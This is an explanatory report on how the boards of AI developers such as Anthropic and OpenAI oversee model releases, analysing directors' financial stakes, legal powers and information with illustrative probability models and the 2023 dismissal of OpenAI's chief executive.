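# Boards of AI developers: directors' financial stakes, powers and information, and how outsiders measure them

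## What a board does at an AI developer

A board of directors is legally responsible for overseeing a company. It appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, approves the largest decisions, and is meant to watch for risks that management has missed or prefers to ignore. Most directors do this part-time, and many sit on several boards. At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, the board is also the last body inside the company that can overrule a chief executive who wants to release a dangerous model.

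Shareholders (American law mostly calls them stockholders) own the company. They elect the directors who make up the board, usually once a year, and vote on a few other matters, such as mergers. Management, the chief executive and other senior executives, runs the company from day to day and answers to the board. When a developer has a new model ready, engineers test it and executives decide whether to release it. Directors may read a summary of the tests, hear about them in a committee meeting, or hear nothing, while most shareholders learn about the model from the news. If directors object to a release, they can tell the chief executive to wait, and can replace a chief executive who refuses.

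### Whom directors owe a duty

A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act for the benefit of the people whose affairs one manages. Directors have two main fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. In an ordinary for-profit company, those interests are close to the stockholders' financial interests, though lawyers disagree about how close. Anthropic explained why in 2023, when it announced its own unusual structure. It said that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in shares, so every mechanism of accountability pushes directors to serve stockholders' financial interests.

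American courts rarely second-guess a decision that informed directors made in good faith and without a personal conflict. A board can usually defend delaying a risky product by arguing that a disaster would hurt stockholders too. That defense is harder to make when the company would get the profit and others would suffer most of the damage.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must consider more than stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic is a PBC. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance those interests with the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and with its stated public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly and "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This balancing can cost investors money.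 According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic warned investors that its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities.

The public benefit corporation (PBC) form has no outside enforcer. Directors must balance profit against other interests, but they choose the weights, and Anthropic conceded in 2023 that the form by itself does not make directors accountable to anyone except stockholders. A PBC board that favored profit in every close case would probably be hard to challenge.

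Companies can also rewrite the purpose or drop it. Anthropic's purpose in 2021 was the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions have the present wording, according to Willison (2026), who read certificates that a researcher had obtained from the state of Delaware. xAI became a benefit corporation under Nevada law in April 2023 and ended that status in May 2024 without announcing it. It was still claiming the status in court a year later, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety.

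A nonprofit has no stockholders. Its directors owe their duty to its charitable mission, and the state attorney general, rather than any owner, can enforce that duty. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, that controls the for-profit OpenAI Group PBC and has the same mission. The OpenAI Foundation dates this structure to October 2025 and ties some of its commitments to reviews that the attorneys general of California and Delaware conducted over a year. The Foundation also has a financial interest in the company. It held shares worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, so the money it can give away grows with the business.

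The legal forms in the table below come mainly from the Future of Life Institute. The Anthropic row comes from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and the OpenAI row comes from OpenAI's *Our structure*. For Google, Meta and xAI, the third column gives the ordinary rule for a for-profit company.

| Developer | Legal form | Who elects the board | As of |
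| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | PBC, listed on Nasdaq | Long-Term Benefit Trust: four of seven directors; stockholders: the rest | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit parent | OpenAI Foundation: all directors of OpenAI Group | June 2026 |
| Google (Google DeepMind) | For-profit | Stockholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company | July 2026 |
| Meta | For-profit | Stockholders | July 2026 |
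| xAI | For-profit, part of SpaceX since February 2026 | Stockholders of SpaceX | July 2026 |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees who hold no financial stake in Anthropic. "Stockholders" in the third column can mean very few people, because some shares carry far more votes than others. For example, SpaceX's stock-market listing in June 2026 concentrated power with its chief executive, Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

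### Why AI strains ordinary oversight

Every large company can hurt people who never dealt with it. Anthropic argued in 2023 that AI could do so on an unprecedented scale, and that the default rules of corporate governance work worst for this kind of harm. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain over price and terms, but the general public has no contract with the company and so no way to charge it for a risk. Stockholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, however large the damage. Insurance may not cover the rest. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic warned the damages from a catastrophe could be too large for it to insure. A director who thinks only about stockholders will therefore consider only a small part of the harm in the worst outcomes.

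Regular board meetings can also be too infrequent for directors to keep up with events. Many boards hold them about once a quarter. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds. A director who waited for the next quarterly meeting could have missed the whole episode.

The company holds the test results, incident logs and records of how staff use unreleased models. The Future of Life Institute observes that employees may be the first to notice worrying behavior in a model or careless handling of a risk. The institute's index also recounts that when questioners pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible part in a deadly military strike, he conceded that he did not know how its system had been used. Directors depend on the chief executive's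 reports, so they are unlikely to know about such uses if he does not.

### Three conditions for stopping something dangerous

Suppose management is about to do something that really is dangerous, such as releasing a model that helps people build weapons. For the board to stop it, three things have to be true:

- The board knows. Directors learn of the danger while there is still something to stop. A report that reaches them after the release does not count.
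- The board can act. Directors have the authority to block or delay the decision, or can credibly threaten to replace the chief executive. Authority on paper may not be enough. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and within days he was back as chief executive and most of the directors who had voted to remove him were gone.
- The board is willing. Directors accept what stopping would cost the company, and perhaps themselves.

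The third condition partly concerns directors' own money, but a director with no shares would still feel some of the pressure. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. It also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could probably afford a pause of some months, though perhaps not a long one. Directors also worry that a rival will carry on during a pause. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

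Since all three conditions must hold, the chance that the board stops the dangerous decision is a product:

P(stop) = P(knows in time) × P(can act, if it knows) × P(is willing, if it knows and can)

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities at any developer. Suppose a board has a 0.8 chance of finding out about a dangerous decision in time, a 0.9 chance of having the authority to stop it, and a 0.5 chance of being willing to use that authority. Then P(stop) = 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36. Nearly two in three dangerous decisions would go ahead, even though each factor looks tolerable on its own.

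Raising willingness from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts the result to 0.50. Perfecting authority, from 0.9 to 1, lifts it only to 0.40, and perfecting knowledge gets it to 0.45. Even a board with perfect knowledge and complete authority would stop only half of these decisions if its willingness stayed at 0.5. In general, the gain from adding a little to one factor equals that little multiplied by the other two factors, and this is largest for whichever factor is weakest. (The cheapest improvement may still lie elsewhere. A company can grant its board a new power by amending a document, whereas making directors more willing may mean finding different directors.)

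Because the scores on the three conditions are multiplied, averaging them would be misleading. A board that scores 1, 1 and 0.1 has an average of 0.7 but only a one-in-ten chance of stopping anything.

The model covers only cases where the danger is real, so a board that blocked every release would get a perfect score even though it would be a terrible board.

### The factors move together

Because each probability in the formula is conditional on the ones before it, multiplying them is valid even if they are related. They are related, though, so something that changes one may also change another. A director with a large financial stake may be less willing to halt a release, and may also ask fewer questions, since an awkward answer would call for an expensive decision. For a board at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, the product is 0.50. If a stake lowers willingness from 0.7 to 0.5, the product falls to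 0.36, as before. If it also lowers the chance of finding out from 0.8 to 0.6, the product falls to 0.27. Looking only at willingness would miss about two-fifths of the total drop.

A board's powers can also affect how much it is told. Busy executives have little reason to prepare a careful briefing for directors who cannot act on it, so a board without powers may be told less. But an executive who expects the board to block a release has a motive to tell it less, or to tell it late. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether management must report to the board or can choose what to report. If it can choose, giving the board a stronger veto could backfire by leaving the board less informed.

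Outside observers mostly see how directors behave on matters that reached the board. If management raises only the problems it is already prepared to fix, the directors will look more willing to act than they would be in a real conflict with management.

### The case that boards matter less

Many people would say that boards get too much attention, because regulators, courts and management decide what AI companies do. They have some good examples. A government department had Fable 5 suspended. Shareholder activists raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings for years, and the company pushed back; in August 2026, The Straits Times reports, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei, the CEO, promised on the day Anthropic's shares began trading to take as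 long as necessary over training and releasing models.

Research on the governance of AI companies gives this view some support. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Schuett, 2021) summarizes a paper Schuett wrote with Peter Cihon and Seth Baum on nine types of actors who can steer these companies, including managers, workers, investors, nonprofits and the media. Boards are not one of the nine, and come up only as something investors can replace. In one of the paper's main examples, Google employees leaked information about Project Maven, a military program for classifying drone video, and then signed an open letter against it. Their pressure and the press coverage helped persuade Google's managers to leave the project.

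If the skeptics are right, improving boards matters less. As a rough calculation, suppose a dangerous decision goes ahead only if both the board and everyone else fail to stop it, and that the two act independently. If outside actors and management would stop 80% of such decisions anyway, raising the board's chance of stopping one from 36% to 50% cuts the share that goes ahead from about 13% to 10%. If they would stop only 20%, the same improvement cuts the share from about 51% to 40%, a reduction four times as large. In the first case, a reformer should put most of their effort into inspection powers, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, and treat the board as a backup.

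Regulators and courts do not seem able to replace a board's oversight, at least for decisions that outsiders cannot see. The Commerce Department acted after Fable 5 was public. Courts mostly act after someone has been hurt, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. Neither can do much about a model that a company uses only internally and has told nobody about. Management is an even weaker substitute, because the board's job includes choosing the management. A chief executive's promise lasts only as long as that chief executive keeps it or someone can enforce it.

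## Directors' financial stakes

A director's financial stake is the most easily measured influence on their willingness to hold back a dangerous model. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November 2026, their first day of trading, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. At that price, Dario Amodei's shares were worth about $23 billion, and those of Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, were worth a little under $1 million. If the board held back a dangerous model and the share price fell 2% as a result, Amodei would lose about $461 million on paper and Hastings about $18,000.

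### Kinds of stake

Shares are only the most obvious kind. Directors of AI developers can also have money at risk in these ways:

- Options. An option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price, so it pays off only if the share price ends up higher than that.
- Pay in stock. This usually means restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that the director receives after serving for some time.
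- A seat held for an investor. A partner in a venture capital fund may own no shares personally and still take a cut of the fund's profits.
- Business ties. A director may run a company that buys from the developer or sells to it.
- A nonprofit's shareholding. The directors own nothing, but the charity they oversee does.

One board can include several kinds of director. Anthropic's board had five members in May 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic* (2025). They were two founders, the Amodei siblings; Yasmin Razavi, an investor; Jay Kreps, who ran the data-streaming company Confluent; and Hastings.

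### "Independent" and "disinterested"

Anthropic describes the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust as "financially disinterested". Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that trustees may not buy or hold Anthropic shares, and that their pay cannot depend on the company's profits or actions.

Nasdaq's listing rules hold directors to a much looser test, which mostly concerns how close they are to management. A director fails if the company employed them in the past three years, or paid them more than $120,000 in any twelve months of that period for something other than board work. A director who runs a customer or supplier fails if the payments between the two companies exceed $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's yearly revenue, whichever is more. Anthropic took in about $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, according to the newsletter thezvi. On that base, a customer's chief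 executive could count as an independent Anthropic director even if the customer paid Anthropic $1.75 billion a year. Under Nasdaq's guidance, owning stock does not by itself rule out independence.

Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, whether a director is disinterested depends on the transaction. Amendments of March 2025 define a disinterested director as one who is not a party to the transaction, has no material interest in it, and has no material relationship with anyone who does. A benefit that goes to all stockholders alike does not count as a material interest. A director therefore has an interest when the company buys their house, but not when it releases a model and every share rises 5%, however many shares they own.

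Under Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, owning stock in a public benefit corporation does not by itself give its directors a conflict of interest when they balance profit against the public benefit. The legislature probably had little choice, since otherwise almost every director with shares would be open to challenge. But the rule means that share ownership, the largest financial pressure on these directors, does not count as a conflict on its own.

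Financial Express reports that most of Anthropic's directors are independent, as are all members of its audit and compensation committees, but readers can infer little from this about how much money the directors have at stake in the company.

### A model of when to delay

A small calculation shows how much a director's stake could matter. Suppose a developer worth V has a new model ready. Releasing it now carries a probability p of a disaster that destroys the company and does harm H to everyone else. Delaying the release removes that risk but costs the company a fraction d of V.

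Delay costs dV. Release has an expected cost of p(V + H). Society should therefore delay when

p > dV / (V + H)

A purely financial shareholder bears none of H. They compare dV with pV, the V cancels, and they delay only when

p > d

Suppose delaying a model's release would cost an AI company 2% of its $1 trillion value, while a disaster caused by the model would wipe out the company and do $10 trillion of harm to others. Delay is better for society if the chance of disaster is above about 0.18%, but better for shareholders only if it is above 2%. At a 1% chance, releasing the model has an expected cost to society of $110 billion, against $20 billion for delay, so society should wait. Shareholders would go ahead, because their expected loss from release is only $10 billion. Doubling the harm to others would roughly halve society's threshold and leave the shareholders' threshold unchanged.

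These inputs are illustrative. A 2% loss is small for a stock like Anthropic's, which fell 13% from open to close on its first day of trading. With d = 10%, the thresholds become 0.91% and 10%, and their ratio is still eleven.

Most directors care about more than money. Suppose a director holds a stake worth S and also gives a moral weight of M dollars to avoiding the disaster. Delay costs this director dS, and release has an expected cost of p(S + M), so they favor delay when

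p > dS / (S + M)

If M is $10 million, a director with a $1 million stake has a threshold of 0.18%, and one with a $100 million stake has a threshold of 1.8%. Although both care equally about the disaster, the first behaves exactly as society would want and the second behaves almost like a pure investor.

The match at $1 million is a coincidence of the numbers. (It happens because S/M equals V/H.) With no stake at all the threshold drops to zero, and the director would block a release over any risk, however tiny. That would be too cautious. It happens because the formula gives moral weight to the disaster and none to what a delay costs other people. Suppose instead that the director gives a weight w to each dollar that anyone else loses, investors included, so that M = w(V + H). The rule becomes

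p > d(S + wV) / (S + w(V + H))

When S = 0, w cancels and the director's threshold equals society's, 0.18%. With M still at $10 million, a $1 million stake raises the threshold to 0.35% and a $100 million stake raises it to 1.83%. This version is more realistic, and under it any stake makes a director less cautious than they should be. The figures below use the simpler version because the two nearly agree for large stakes.

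Options can make directors more reluctant to delay than shares do. When the share price is $97.17, exercising an option to buy at $83 brings a gain of $14.17. If a delay lowered the share price by 2%, or $1.94, it would remove 14% of that gain, while a disaster would remove all of it. Ignoring the value of waiting to exercise, a director who held only such options would agree to delay only if the chance of disaster were at least 14%, compared with 2% for a director who held only shares. Old options with a very low exercise price don't have this problem. Financial Express reports that Dario Amodei received options in 2025 at $2.38, which now gain and lose value almost exactly as shares do.

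The model also assumes that a delay removes the whole danger. If a rival would soon release something just as risky, a delay might remove only a quarter of the danger. All the thresholds would then rise fourfold, to 0.73% for society and 8% for the shareholder. A director who votes for release because "someone else will do it anyway" may therefore be reasoning correctly, but the argument is also convenient for a director with a lot of stock.

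### Anthropic's directors

The table uses share counts from the prospectus, as Financial Express reports them. The counts include the effect of the share offering but not any purchases that directors were considering. The last two columns assume a 2% fall in the share price and use the simple formula with M at $10 million.

| Director | Shares | Value at $97.17 | Loss from a 2% fall | Threshold for delay |
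| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | 237,259,602 | $23.1 billion | $461 million | 2.00% |
| Daniela Amodei | 238,030,562 | $23.1 billion | $463 million | 2.00% |
| Vas Narasimhan | 176,050 | $17.1 million | $342,000 | 1.26% |
| Reed Hastings | 9,410 | $0.9 million | $18,000 | 0.17% |
| Christopher Liddell | 9,410 | $0.9 million | $18,000 | 0.17% |

M should not be the same for everyone, since somebody with $23 billion would surely pay more than $10 million to prevent a catastrophe. But to reach society's threshold of 0.18%, M has to be ten times the stake, or $231 billion for each of the Amodeis.

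The other five co-founders, who are not directors, hold similar amounts. On 30 September 2026, each of the seven had between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares, the class the public can buy. These counts include some options and stock units and, for Dario Amodei, 4.6 million shares that he can vote but charitable funds own. Each founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering, about 1.4% of their holding, for roughly $280 million before tax, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic's $1.5tn IPO puts seven co-founders on path to $20bn fortunes each*.

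A founder's yearly pay is small compared with the value of their shares. Dario Amodei's 2025 pay package came to $17.96 million and Daniela Amodei's to $16.41 million, mostly in stock units and options. A 0.1% move in the share price now changes the value of either founder's stake by more than their pay for that year.

Anthropic adopted a policy in September 2026 that will pay outside directors $100,000 a year in cash and, starting in 2027, $325,000 a year in stock. Committee chairs get another $30,000 in cash. A director who serves four years would collect $1.3 million of stock, valued when Anthropic grants it. If M is around $10 million, that stock implies a threshold of about 0.23%, and paying directors in stock would do little harm. For a director who would give up only $1 million to avoid the disaster, the threshold rises to 1.1%.

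Buying shares can give a director a much larger stake than stock awards do. Financial Express reports that Bodhi LLC, a company that Narasimhan and his wife own, bought Anthropic preferred shares for $9,999,614, equal to about 31 years of the new stock awards. Narasimhan had joined the board in April, and the purchase was part of the Series H funding round, which Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* dates to May 2026. The holding was worth about $16.5 million after the first day of trading. The trustees who nominated him are not allowed to own shares, but their restrictions don't stop them from choosing directors who do. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

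Liddell and his wife told Anthropic before the offering that they might buy up to $3 million of shares. If they bought the full amount at the $83 offer price, his stake rose to about $4.4 million and his threshold rose to 0.61%.

Razavi has no shares in her own name, but she is a general partner at Spark Capital, whose funds have reportedly put $777 million into Anthropic and hold a stake worth about $7 billion. She disclaims ownership of these shares and the prospectus leaves them out of her holdings, so a reader who looked only at the ownership table would think she had the smallest financial interest of anyone on the board. Venture firms commonly keep about a fifth of their funds' profits, which for Spark's gain would be about $1.2 billion. Razavi's share of that isn't public, but if it were a tenth, her threshold would be 1.85%.

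Amazon and Google have far larger stakes than any director. After the offering they held 14.7% and 13.7% of Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Both sell computing to Anthropic, so a pause that reduced its need for computing could cost them money as shareholders and as suppliers. Their shares carry no votes, so they would have to apply any pressure through contracts and conversations.

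### OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta

OpenAI had not listed its shares when Anthropic did, and outsiders know much less about what OpenAI's directors own. Sam Altman told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he had no equity in the company. Other directors have had business ties with OpenAI. As of 2024, Adam D'Angelo ran Quora, whose chatbot service Poe sells access to models from OpenAI and its rivals. Bret Taylor, the chair, had co-founded Sierra, which builds customer-service agents partly on OpenAI's models. It is hard to tell whether such ties favor a faster or slower release. A customer may want the new model quickly, but one that also buys from rivals loses less from a delay.

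The OpenAI Startup Fund is the subject of the best-known dispute about a director's interests at OpenAI. The company launched the fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, using money from Microsoft and other outside partners. Altman legally owned and controlled it. OpenAI described this as temporary and said that he had no financial interest in the fund. In spring 2024, OpenAI transferred control to Ian Hathaway, who helped run the fund. Helen Toner, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman, said on a podcast in May 2024 that he had not told the board he owned the fund, even though he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

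If OpenAI's account is right, the fund did not add to Altman's stake as the model defines it. It was still a serious matter, because the other directors needed to know about the fund to judge whether he had a conflict, and according to Toner they found out late and not from him.

Alphabet and Meta pay outside directors mostly in stock, with yearly awards worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, as Anthropic's new policy does. As of 2025, both boards also include founders with very large holdings, Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta. AI is one of several businesses at these companies, so delaying a model might reduce the share price by a smaller fraction, d, than it would at Anthropic. A lower d lowers everyone's threshold, but the gap between shareholders and society remains because H is still missing from the shareholders' side.

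Alphabet owns a stake in Anthropic, so if Google paused a model and customers moved to Anthropic, Alphabet's shareholders would get back about 14 cents of each dollar of value Anthropic gained. That should slightly reduce what a pause at Google would cost them.

### Money that belongs to charity

The Straits Times reports that all seven Anthropic co-founders pledged in the prospectus to give 80% of their personal equity to charitable causes. If they value only the equity they will keep, the pledge cuts each stake from about $23 billion to $4.6 billion. It also cuts the moral weight needed to reach society's threshold from $231 billion to $46 billion, which is still a large amount.

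They may not feel that way about the other 80%, which they have promised to give away. They presumably want to do something with that $18 billion, and a 2% fall in the share price would cut their future donations by about $370 million. An altruistic founder could mind this more than losing spending money. That concern would also be easier to justify, to themselves and to others, than an ordinary wish to get richer.

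Hastings is a smaller example. A donor-advised fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of Anthropic shares in the offering. Such a fund is an account at a charity, where the donor gives up the money permanently and then recommends where the grants should go. The full amount would be about 380 times the value of his own stock units at the offer price, and it doesn't count as his. If he cared about the fund's money as much as his own, his threshold would rise from 0.17% to about 1.9%.

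OpenAI's structure creates this problem. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion. Each $100 billion increase in the company's valuation adds about $26 billion to the Foundation's stake, before dilution from new shares. A 2% fall in October 2025 would have cost the Foundation $2.6 billion, which is more than the total assets of most foundations. Even a Foundation director who owned no OpenAI stock would oversee a charity whose ability to fund medical research and AI safety work depends almost entirely on the share price.

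Whether this biases the directors depends on how much of H, the outside harm, they count. The Foundation's mission covers all of humanity, so in principle they should count all of it. If they do, the simple formula, with S at $130 billion and M at the full $10 trillion, gives a threshold of 0.03%, and the endowment barely affects the decision. If they count only a tenth of H, the threshold is 0.23%, still close to society's. If they count a hundredth, it is 1.1%. The risk is that directors may discount H because it is a guess about something that has never happened, while a grant budget is concrete, with staff and applicants waiting for it.

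Anthropic has a smaller version of the same arrangement. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the Trust, will be one of the first managers of the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, and thezvi's account of the share classes implies that the fund will hold nonvoting Anthropic stock. Shah may not own shares himself, but he would help run a charity whose assets depend on the value of Anthropic's stock.

### The case for letting directors own shares

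Investors usually want directors to own stock because they worry that a director with nothing at risk will skim the board papers, defer to the chief executive and collect the fee. Shares give directors a reason to pay attention. They also lose value if the company ruins itself, so they should make directors care about its long-run survival.

The three-factor formula for P(stop) can test the first argument. Suppose a stake makes directors more attentive, raising their chance of knowing in time from 0.6 to 0.8, but lowers their willingness from 0.7 to 0.5. With authority at 0.9, P(stop) falls from 0.38 to 0.36 because the drop in willingness more than cancels the benefit of the added attention.

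Modest cash payments also seem to change what directors do. In *Do Directors Perform for Pay?* (2008), Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira found that directors of US companies were less likely to have poor attendance when the fee for each meeting was higher, even though the fees averaged only about $1,000, a trivial sum for most of these people. Better attendance does not necessarily mean that directors ask hard questions.

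The argument about survival is stronger than the model suggests, because the model treats every dollar as equally valuable, whereas someone with a whole fortune in one company has a lot to fear from losing it. Suppose a founder has $23.05 billion in Anthropic shares and no other wealth except the $280 million from the offering, and that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them (logarithmic utility). A 2% loss on the shares then lowers utility by 0.020 units, and losing all of them lowers it by 4.42. On financial grounds alone, the founder would delay once the chance of disaster passed 0.45%. With $2 billion outside the company, the figure would be 0.73%.

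That is much closer to society's 0.18% than to the 2% of an investor who spreads money over hundreds of companies. Founders with concentrated fortunes might therefore be safer to have on a board than diversified funds. But their shares give them a reason to prevent only disasters that would ruin the company. They would have no financial reason to worry about a model doing enormous harm if nobody could trace the harm to the developer, or if the developer survived it.

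A director may also sell before anything goes wrong. If there is only a half chance that they will still own the shares when the disaster comes, the threshold for a director who cares only about money doubles from 2% to 4%. Executives at two failed investment banks did sell early. *The Wages of Failure* (2010), by Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann, found that the top five executives at Bear Stearns together received about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and the top five at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. They lost a great deal when the banks collapsed, but they had already made enough to be very rich.

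Other research on ownership and risk is suggestive at best. In *Management Ownership and Market Valuation* (1988), Randall Morck, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny compared 371 of the largest US companies in 1980. Market value relative to assets rose with the board's combined ownership up to 5%, fell between 5% and 25%, and then rose again. They counted executives on the board together with outside directors, and they measured value to investors, which leaves out H.

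Banks are a better comparison for AI developers because deposit insurance shifts part of banks' losses to the public. In *Ownership Structure, Deregulation, and Bank Risk Taking* (1990), Anthony Saunders, Elizabeth Strock and Nickolaos Travlos studied 38 US bank holding companies from 1978 to 1985. Banks whose managers owned more of the stock took significantly more risk, especially in 1979–1982, as the government loosened regulation. This is what the model predicts when owners keep the gains and others bear some of the losses. But the sample is small and old, and the study concerns managers more than outside directors, so it is only weak evidence that financial stakes make AI boards less careful.

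### What could reduce the conflict

Recusal, where a director with a conflict leaves the room and doesn't vote, works well for contracts. Altman was a large shareholder in Reddit when OpenAI agreed to license its data in May 2024, and OpenAI said that its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it. A decision to release a model is different, because everyone with shares has the same conflict. Anthropic might have no directors left to vote if everyone with a direct or indirect stake recused themselves.

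Fixed cash pay would remove the financial stake that comes from board service itself. Anthropic already pays its trustees $400,000 a year in cash, plus $25,000 for the chair, and could replace its directors' $325,000 stock awards with cash at little cost. Large cash fees create a weaker problem because they don't fall with the share price, but someone who depends on $400,000 a year may still not want to upset whoever decides on their reappointment.

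A ban on buying shares would do more, because one purchase can outweigh decades of awards. A developer could apply the trustees' rule to all outside directors, or only to those on its safety committee, and ask new directors to sell the shares they already own. Some good candidates would probably refuse. The ban would also have to cover family companies and charitable funds that a director advises, or it would miss some of the largest sums.

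Founders would find it harder to sell their shares. Selling $23 billion of stock would take years and might push the price down. Anthropic's structure also discourages selling, because a founder who sells too many shares can lose their place in the company through which the founders exercise their joint voting power.

A founder's pledge to give away shares can help, depending on its terms. A founder who promises to give them away eventually still has reason to watch the price until then. Moving the shares to a charitable fund now makes the gift irrevocable, but if the fund keeps them, the size of its future grants still depends on Anthropic's value. The pledge would do most for the founder's judgment if the charity received the shares early and sold them soon afterward, because neither would then lose money on those shares if the board delayed a model.

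## The power to appoint and remove, and who holds it

Directors who are willing to accept the losses from stopping a release still need a way to stop it. Nearly every board can dismiss the chief executive, and management cannot lawfully refuse. But this power is all or nothing. A board that wants to hold a model back for six weeks has to threaten to remove the chief executive, and then deal with the turmoil if the threat fails.

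The delay model can put a rough number on this. In the earlier example, where the company's value V was $1 trillion and the harm to others H was $10 trillion, society should delay if the chance of disaster was above 0.18%. Now suppose the board can get its delay only by dismissing the chief executive, which costs a fraction c of the company's value and has a probability q of holding. If the turmoil costs the same whether or not the dismissal holds, the board should act when

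p > cV / (q(V + H))

With c at 20% and q at 1, the threshold is 1.8%, ten times the previous figure. Even directors with no financial stake who cared about exactly what society cares about would let through a model with a 1% chance of disaster. If the dismissal has only a 50% chance of holding, the threshold doubles to 3.6%.

A board loses little by threatening to remove the chief executive if the chief executive gives way, so this power may be more useful to boards than the formula suggests. But the threat only works if the chief executive believes that the board would carry it out and that the removal would not be reversed.

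### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors voted to dismiss Altman and to remove Brockman from the board. In a public statement, they said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their oversight. They gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, heard the news just before the public did.

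On Saturday the chief operating officer told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, safety or security practices. Investors and executives pressed the directors to reinstate Altman. Talks failed on Sunday night, and the directors hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch, as the second interim chief executive. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there.

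On Monday the staff published a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees also had money at risk, since investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* (2024) lists Microsoft, venture capitalists and these staff shareholders as sources of the pressure on the board.

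Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers joined him. Altman and Brockman did not initially get their board seats back, and Altman agreed to an outside investigation. The law firm WilmerHale finished the investigation in March 2024 and concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Altman rejoined the board that month.

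### What the directors could make stick

The directors' legal position was about as strong as a board's can be. They had a majority, with four of the six votes, no stockholders could vote them out, and they chose their own successors. They still had this authority on Tuesday night, and they gave it up in a negotiation.

OpenAI's directors had very little bargaining power because the staff could leave together for Microsoft, which was offering to match their pay and already had a license to use OpenAI's technology. The directors would then have controlled a company with hardly any employees. If they were worried about dangerous AI, that might not have helped much, because the same people would have gone on building similar models at Microsoft with no nonprofit above them.

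In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. Three directors had left earlier in 2023, which made the vote possible. He had written a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct for the outside directors. He said he had not expected the staff to cheer, but had not expected them to feel strongly either. He thought the board had rushed the process because its members were inexperienced.

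In her May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said the directors told almost nobody about their plan because they believed Altman would do everything he could to undermine them if he learned of it. She also said employees heard they had only two options: Altman would come back with a new board, or the company would be destroyed.

The secrecy probably helped the directors win the vote but made the dismissal less likely to last. They had not prepared Microsoft, found a successor whom the staff trusted, or assembled reasons they were ready to publish. This case shows that q can be low even when a board has full legal authority. It does not show that dismissals at AI developers always fail, because a better-prepared board might have succeeded.

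The OpenAI Foundation elects the directors of the for-profit company, but nobody outside the Foundation elects the Foundation's directors. When the present structure began in October 2025, nearly the same people sat on both boards. The Foundation's board can therefore add little independent judgment about whether the company's board is doing its job.

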